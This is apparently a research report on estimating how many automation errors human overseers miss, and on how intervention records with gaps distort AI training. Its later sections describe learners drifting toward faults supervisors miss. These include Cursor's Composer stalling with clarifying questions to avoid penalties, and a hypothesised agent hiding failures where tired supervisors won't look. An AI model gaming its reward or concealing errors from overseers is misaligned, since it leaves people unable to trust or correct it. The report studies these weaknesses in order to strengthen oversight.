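If the manager knows where errors are likely, it makes sense to check more cases there. Suppose that 80% of the missed errors fall among the 5% of accepted cases that are unusual. Checking all of these, about 496 cases, would take the same work as the random sample but find about 112 errors instead of seven. The manager still needs a smaller random sample of the ordinary cases to find errors where none were suspected.

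### Asking a second reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer goes through all 10,000 cases and finds 80 errors, 40 of which are among the 60 that the operators caught. The reviewer has therefore found two-thirds of the operators' errors. If the reviewer found two-thirds of all errors, the total is

60 × 80 ÷ 40 = 120.

This is the *capture-recapture* formula. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. It assumes that the two catches are independent, which here means that the reviewer is no more likely to find an error the operators caught than one they missed.

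Here the assumption fails, and the answer is 80 too low. Between them, the operators and the reviewer found only 100 different errors, and both tended to miss the same hard ones. The example with obvious and plausible errors produces exactly this pattern:

| | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the aid | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Caught by the operators | 55 | 5 | 60 |
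| Found by the second reviewer | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expected in both sets | 39.6 | 0.4 | 40 |

The two catches are independent within each kind of error, but not across all the errors. Independence across all of them would give an overlap of 24, and the larger overlap of 40 makes the reviewer look more thorough than they were. The usual 95% interval does not reveal the problem, because it runs from about 105 to 134 and excludes the true figure. Applying the formula to each kind separately would work in principle, but the expected overlap for plausible errors is only 0.4, so the actual overlap would usually be zero, and the formula divides by it.

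Real readers do seem to find the same cancers difficult. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined 95 cancers, 15 of which were missed by at least one human first reader. The missed cancers included six of the 15 lobular cancers but only nine of the other 80. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a second reader would often miss what the first one missed.

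Two people who see the same wrong recommendation are more likely to make the same mistake, so a second reviewer should see neither the aid's output nor the operators' decisions. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The operators certainly missed the 40 errors that only the reviewer found, and they may well have missed many more. If the formula gives 120 while a random sample suggests about 200, a likely reason is that the reviewer and the operators overlooked many of the same errors.

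### Waiting for outcomes

Some missed errors are discovered later, as when a patient returns with the disease that a test failed to show, or a bridge that passed inspection develops a crack. If a quarter of the aid's 140 missed errors lead to a complaint within a year, the manager will learn of 35. Adding the 60 correct overrides gives 95 known errors and an apparent catch rate of 63%, about twice the true rate of 30%. To correct this, the manager would have to know what share of missed errors are ever discovered.

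Breast screening programmes have followed outcomes for decades. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* (2025) covers 901,133 screening examinations in the Netherlands between 1999 and 2019, which detected 5,683 cancers. Another 1,446 cancers were diagnosed between screenings, and reviewers judged that 345 of them, about a quarter, had been visible at the last screening and should have led to a referral.

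Counting only those 345 as misses gives a catch rate of 94%. But reviewers judged that another 992 cancers, found at a later screening, had been missed at the one before. Including them lowers the catch rate to 81%. A programme that counted only the cancers found between screenings would overlook nearly three-quarters of its known misses. Even 81% may be too high, because some missed cancers may never have been found.

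Only some later cancers were misses. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* (2024), a Finnish study, separates cancers that a reader overlooked from those not visible on the earlier mammogram, those that had shown only slight, nonspecific signs, and those that no mammogram showed even at diagnosis. Only the overlooked cancers clearly meet the definition of a needed intervention.

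Whether a slight sign on a mammogram counts as an overlooked cancer depends on the reviewer. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* (2020) reports that up to half of cancers leave visible findings on earlier mammograms, from minor marks that look benign to obvious misses. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers knew about the later cancer. A fairer review would mix the earlier mammograms of women who developed cancer with those of women who did not, without telling the reviewers which were which.

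Outcomes also arrive slowly. If women attend screening every two years, the catch rate for this year's readers will not be known for at least two years, and the software may have changed by then.

### Watching people work

An observer can record errors that don't show up in logs or outcomes, as observers in airline cockpits do when neither pilot notices a mistake. The observer can also see whether someone looked at the evidence, which helps distinguish failing to check from deciding to trust the aid.

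Observation is too slow for measuring how often operators catch rare errors. An observer who watched them handle 500 recommendations would see about ten errors, of which the operators might catch three. The 95% interval for that catch rate runs from about 11% to 60%, so the number of needed interventions could be from 100 to 560. Narrowing that range would require watching for much longer. As in cockpit audits, a false display may also mislead the observer, and operators may be more careful when they are watched. Observation is more useful for learning why people miss errors than for estimating how many they miss.

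### Why laboratory rates do not transfer

If an organisation has done none of this and borrows a catch rate from an experiment instead, its estimate depends almost entirely on which experiment it picks. The manager's 60 correct overrides imply 69 needed interventions at the 87.5% catch rate from the 1989 radar experiment, 182 at the 33% from the gauge experiment, and 441 at the 13.6% from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. The middle figure happens to be nearly right, but the manager has no way of knowing that.

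Automation fails more often in the laboratory than at work, which tends to raise the share of failures that people catch, while participants' inexperience and the low stakes tend to lower it. A laboratory rate therefore isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the rate at work. Sánchez likewise warns against applying the figures from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice.

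The unaided baseline also depends on the cases. Medical students missed half of the prescribing errors without any alerts, while Skitka's students missed hardly any of the critical events without their aid. Compared with these baselines, failures to alert added more misses in the flight task (38 percentage points) than in prescribing (29), even though the total miss rate was higher in prescribing (78% against 41%).

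Experiments are a better guide to where an organisation should look. They give reason to sample more heavily from busy periods, plausible errors and cases that take a lot of work to check, and to doubt any catch rate near 100% that nobody has measured.

The table gives the share of automation errors that people missed or followed, and the share of the same or closely comparable cases that people got wrong without the automation. Even a competent person might not have been able to correct some of the automation errors. The table leaves out the icing experiment, which counted stalls that pilots may not have been able to prevent, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which reported scores averaged over cases with and without planted errors.

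| Experiment | Task | Participants | Missed or followed | Unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone, 1989 | Finding aircraft conflicts that the aid missed | Students | 12.5% | 10% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant reliability | Watching gauges while steering and pumping fuel | Mostly non-specialists | 67% | No comparable figure |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, variable reliability | The same | Mostly non-specialists | 18% | No comparable figure |
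| de Waard and colleagues | Taking over from an automated car | Drivers in a simulator | 50% | None |
| Skitka and colleagues, silent aid | Responding to flight events | Students | 41% | 3% |
| Skitka and colleagues, wrong directive | The same | Students | 65% | None |
| Mosier, Palmer and Degani | Engine emergency with an electronic checklist | Airline pilots | 75% | 25% with a paper checklist |
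| Mosier, Skitka and colleagues | Noticing automation failures in flight | Airline pilots | 55% | None |
| Bahner and colleagues | Diagnosing spacecraft faults | Engineering students | 74% | None |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | The same | Engineering students | 43% | 7% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | The same | Engineering students | 12.5% | None |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, missing alert | Spotting an unsafe medicine | Medical students | 78% | 49% |
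| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, false alert | Prescribing a safe medicine | Medical students | 64% | 7% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Finding cancers that the software left unmarked | Film readers | 79% | 54% |
| Taib and colleagues | Finding cancers that the AI missed | Mammogram readers | 61% | 29% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Reading ECGs with a wrong suggestion | Hospital residents | 52% | 43% |
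| Lindow and colleagues | Correcting false ECG diagnoses in real care | Primary care doctors | 47% | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Grading mammograms with a wrong suggestion | Radiologists, inexperienced to very experienced | 80% to 55% | None |
| Rainey and colleagues | Reading X-rays with a wrong AI verdict | Student and qualified radiographers | 42.5% | 38%, from their own earlier answers |
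| Cusacovich and colleagues | Diagnosing simulated patients with a wrong AI suggestion | Family doctors | 56% | 39% |
| Anthropic | Rejecting a dangerous command | Paid testers | 86% | None |

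## Training AI systems on intervention records with gaps

Developers also use intervention records as training data. A person watches a robot or software agent work and takes over when its behaviour looks bad, and the developer trains the system to need fewer takeovers. If the training treats every moment without a takeover as approved, any bad behaviour that the person missed becomes an example of good behaviour.

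### How silence becomes approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, gave a clear early statement of this approach. They assume that the person considers some range of behaviour good enough, leaves the robot alone within that range, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. The training data then fall into three groups:

- Steps well before a takeover, or in a run without one, count as good enough.
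- Steps just before a takeover count as bad.
- The person's own actions during a takeover count as examples to copy.

The system learns a penalty for each action in each situation. Training pushes the penalty below a threshold for good-enough actions and above it for bad ones. It also gives the action the person chose a lower penalty than the alternatives.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a right turn without hitting the walls. They compared their method with HG-DAgger, which copies only what the person does during takeovers. The HG-DAgger car stopped colliding after 560 steps of driving, compared with 1,120 for the car that also learned from periods when the person didn't intervene, but it wove jerkily because its examples were mostly recoveries from trouble. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the other car and 0.0114 for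 a human driver. Periods without intervention can therefore provide useful information, at least when an attentive expert is watching a car take one corner. In simulation, a supervisor who almost never intervened gave the car too little feedback to learn from.

Several later methods also learn from periods when the person does not intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, describe one that gives a negative reward at each takeover and zero everywhere else, and two that copy the robot's own actions from uninterrupted stretches. They write that a person's choice not to intervene means the robot's actions were "already good enough".

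### Seventy approvals that nobody gave

Suppose a robot enters a certain situation 100 times and does the wrong thing every time, but the supervisor takes over only 30 times. A learning system that counts each lack of intervention as approval records 30 objections and 70 approvals, so the behaviour looks acceptable most of the time.

If the developer knows that the catch rate is 30%, dividing the 30 recorded takeovers by 0.30 gives the correct number of needed takeovers, 100. But this works only if the rate is the same in every situation. Suppose 30% is the average for two situations that each need 100 takeovers, and the supervisor makes 50 in one and 10 in the other. Dividing by 0.30 gives 167 and 33. The first figure is impossible if the robot entered the situation only 100 times, which might alert the developer. The second looks plausible but is a third of the true number. The division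 also magnifies needless takeovers, so six in a harmless situation would become 20 apparent faults.

A late takeover also produces wrong labels. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. If a supervisor reacts 40 steps after the robot goes wrong, the first 25 of those steps are labeled good enough, including the one where the mistake began.

### People take over late

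In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained simulated cars on human experts' takeovers, many of which were late. Some of the delay was deliberate, because the researchers asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as the cars improved. But on several occasions the expert "simply did not react in time", and sometimes an expert noticed a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

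The researchers compared Spencer's method and HG-DAgger with their own method, which takes account of how late each takeover was. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Share of runs that failed | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as approval (Spencer's method) | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Silence ignored (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
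| Delay taken into account | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, the car trained to treat a lack of intervention as approval drove fastest and failed every time, even though Zhu and colleagues had left the 30 steps before each takeover out of its approved examples. They blame the failures on examples that counted as approved although the experts had never really approved them. At the roundabout, however, the same method did better than HG-DAgger, so treating a slow supervisor's lack of intervention as approval is not always worse than ignoring it.

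Delayed intervention also harms systems that learn nothing from periods without intervention. A late takeover shows the system how to escape an imminent crash, but not how to avoid getting close to one. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and an automated expert, HG-DAgger failed about three times as often after training on long delays as after training on the same amount of data with short delays.

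In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three handling tasks to study when people take over. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Instead, people tended to take over after progress had stalled or gone backwards. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices similarly relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping. A robot that makes steady progress while doing something subtly wrong would presumably prompt fewer takeovers, though neither study tested this.

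### Two faults in the wrong order

Uneven catch rates can make a learner treat the worse of two faults as the lesser one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse systems that receive a penalty of 1 whenever a supervisor stops them. The average penalty for an action is then the probability that the supervisor stops it, so a fault that supervisors rarely notice costs the system little. Weighting each penalty by the harm done does not necessarily solve the problem:

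| | Conspicuous fault | Inconspicuous fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harm each time | 1 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Average penalty, ignoring harm | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average penalty, weighted by harm | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second fault does five times as much harm, but its penalty is smaller even after weighting. If the system can avoid one fault only by committing the other, training will push it towards the second. Over 100 occasions, takeovers would fall from 90 to 10 and harm would rise from 100 to 500. A developer who stopped training once takeovers became rare would be left with a system that commits the more harmful fault.

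Dividing both penalties by an overall catch rate doesn't change their order. If the two faults are equally common, the overall rate is 50%, and the weighted penalties become 1.8 and 1.0. Dividing each penalty by its own catch rate restores the true values of 1 and 5. Without this correction, the order is wrong whenever the factor by which the conspicuous fault is more likely to be caught, here nine, exceeds the factor by which the other fault is more harmful, here five.

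### 2,784 people checking an AI's labels

*Bias in the Loop* provides evidence that people catch some kinds of error more often than others, though the ratio is much smaller than nine to one. In this randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Developers often have people check labels this way before training a model on them, and a wrong label that the checker accepts enters the training data as correct.

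Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as a mistaken digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. Each person saw just ten tables, so a few hard ones may explain much of the gap. Some participants may also have lacked the knowledge to apply the rules.

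Suppose a data set starts with 100 errors of each kind: spelling, wrong year, wrong category and broken rule. At these catch rates, about 133 of the 400 errors would remain after checking, and 69 of them would be broken rules. Checking would remove two-thirds of the errors but raise broken rules from 25% to 52% of those that remain. That could matter for training, because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a pattern, while scattered typing errors partly cancel out.

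The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias, partly because participants randomly assigned to type in the right figure corrected fewer wrong suggestions. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the other participants). The extra effort mainly changed which errors remained. More of them were the AI's own mistakes, which is a particular concern if the labels are used to train its successor.

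The evidence linking a favourable view of AI to accepting wrong suggestions is weaker, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random and measured them for only 1,230 of the participants. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the accepted errors the suggestions caused.

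### Does training favour errors that people miss?

A system can drift towards errors that its supervisor misses, even if it doesn't understand the supervisor. Training strengthens whatever behaviour receives the smallest penalty, and unnoticed errors receive no penalty.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process. In a simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. This behaviour was useless, but the supervisor had no reason to stop it and hadn't missed anything.

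Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reported a similar problem in a post about training its Composer model partly on interactions with real users. According to the company, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Users could see that they were getting questions instead of code, so the error wasn't hidden, but the model had still learned to exploit a gap in its penalties.

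Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents could come to exploit tired supervisors in the same way. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. An agent that could predict what a supervisor was unlikely to inspect might also learn to put its failures there. Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on known weaknesses in human oversight and do not test it. The robot and annotation experiments also did not measure whether a system trained on real people's interventions made more of the errors those people missed. Researchers could test this by planting conspicuous and inconspicuous faults, training a system on people's takeovers, and counting every fault before and after training.

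### Leaving silence unlabelled

The simplest remedy is to draw no conclusion when a person doesn't intervene, as HG-DAgger does. As the jerky car shows, the system then learns little about ordinary good behaviour, so it needs another source of information about the task.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use a separate reward for completing the task. Their method adds a bonus for the person's actions during takeovers, to encourage the robot to try similar ones, and uses the task reward to judge everything else. It has to keep the bonus out of its estimates of how good earlier situations were. Otherwise, the bonus would also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the robot might learn to make them. In tests on simulated and real robots, success rates were 10% to 50% higher than with competing methods. But a task reward can correct for missed takeovers only if it detects the fault, and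 it may give full marks to a robot that delivers a cup with a hairline crack.

Pronovost and colleagues instead keep the system close to an earlier version that already has some skill at the task. Their lander learned to land, and the method still worked in simulation when stops came late or the supervisor missed some at random. Random misses are the easier case because they weaken every penalty in roughly the same proportion. If the earlier version already made a mistake that is hard to notice, staying close to that version would help preserve the mistake.

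### Modelling the supervisor

Silence from someone who is watching closely is better evidence than silence from someone who is distracted. Suppose that a robot makes a mistake in 20% of its visits to a situation, and that nobody takes over needlessly:

| Supervisor | Catch rate | Chance that silence hides a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 5% |
| Distracted | 10% | 18% |

A learner could therefore give more weight to a lack of intervention when the supervisor seems attentive. Eye tracking could help identify those periods, although people in the gauge experiments missed failures even with the gauges directly in view.

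Korkmaz and Bıyık model other reasons for silence. In their model, the chance of a takeover is

*P*(takeover) = Φ(*H* − *R* − *c*),

where *H* is the value of what the person would do, *R* is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and *c* is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A person is more likely to step in when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because more is at stake. The effort term fits the annotation experiment, where people corrected less when correcting took more work.

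The model also implies that someone who overestimates the robot won't intervene when it makes mistakes. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume, however, that people know what the robot is likely to do, which they acknowledge is a limitation. In a study with ten participants, their model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network did, but predicting when people take over is different from identifying when they should have. If people never take over in some situation, takeover data alone can't be used to tell whether the robot is doing well or people are missing its errors.

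Zhu and colleagues recover some of the missing information by asking the expert, after a takeover, to rate how late it was. The four-point scale runs from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that the expert could no longer prevent. The learning algorithm then treats behaviour that led to a takeover as worse than behaviour the expert let pass when equally or less tolerant. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the tolerance level they had asked the experts to apply, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%.

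Part of the method's success came from runs without a supervisor, in which the learner gave every crash the worst rating. Without those runs, the failure rate was 50%. A crash is evidence of a mistake even if no one was watching, but an error that causes neither a crash nor a takeover still gets no rating.

### Asking about a sample

A system can also ask for a judgement instead of waiting for someone to object. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that asks for help when it predicts that a person would take over. In simulation, this method needed fewer interventions than comparable ones, but the researchers did not test it with real people. Because the robot bases its predictions on past takeovers, it would rarely ask about the faults that its supervisor tends to miss.

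Choosing silent cases at random avoids this problem. Suppose that each of the two faults in the earlier example occurs 1,000 times and that a reviewer judges a tenth of the silent cases:

| | Conspicuous fault | Inconspicuous fault |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 900 | 100 |
| Silent cases | 100 | 900 |
| Faults found in the sample | 10 | 90 |
| Estimated total (takeovers + 10 × sample) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
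| Estimated harm | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The order is now right, and the developer didn't need to know either catch rate. Even if the reviewer found only half of the inconspicuous faults in the sample, the estimated harm would be 2,750, still well above 1,000. The order would be wrong only if the reviewer found fewer than about one in nine. In practice the sample would also include silent cases with no fault, so the reviewer would have more than 100 cases to judge.

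An explicit approval is useful only if the person has examined the case. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so a system that asked for approval in the same way would collect many useless labels. Reviewers need enough time and few enough requests to examine each case, and planted errors can show whether they do. *Bias in the Loop* also recommends having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person judging it.
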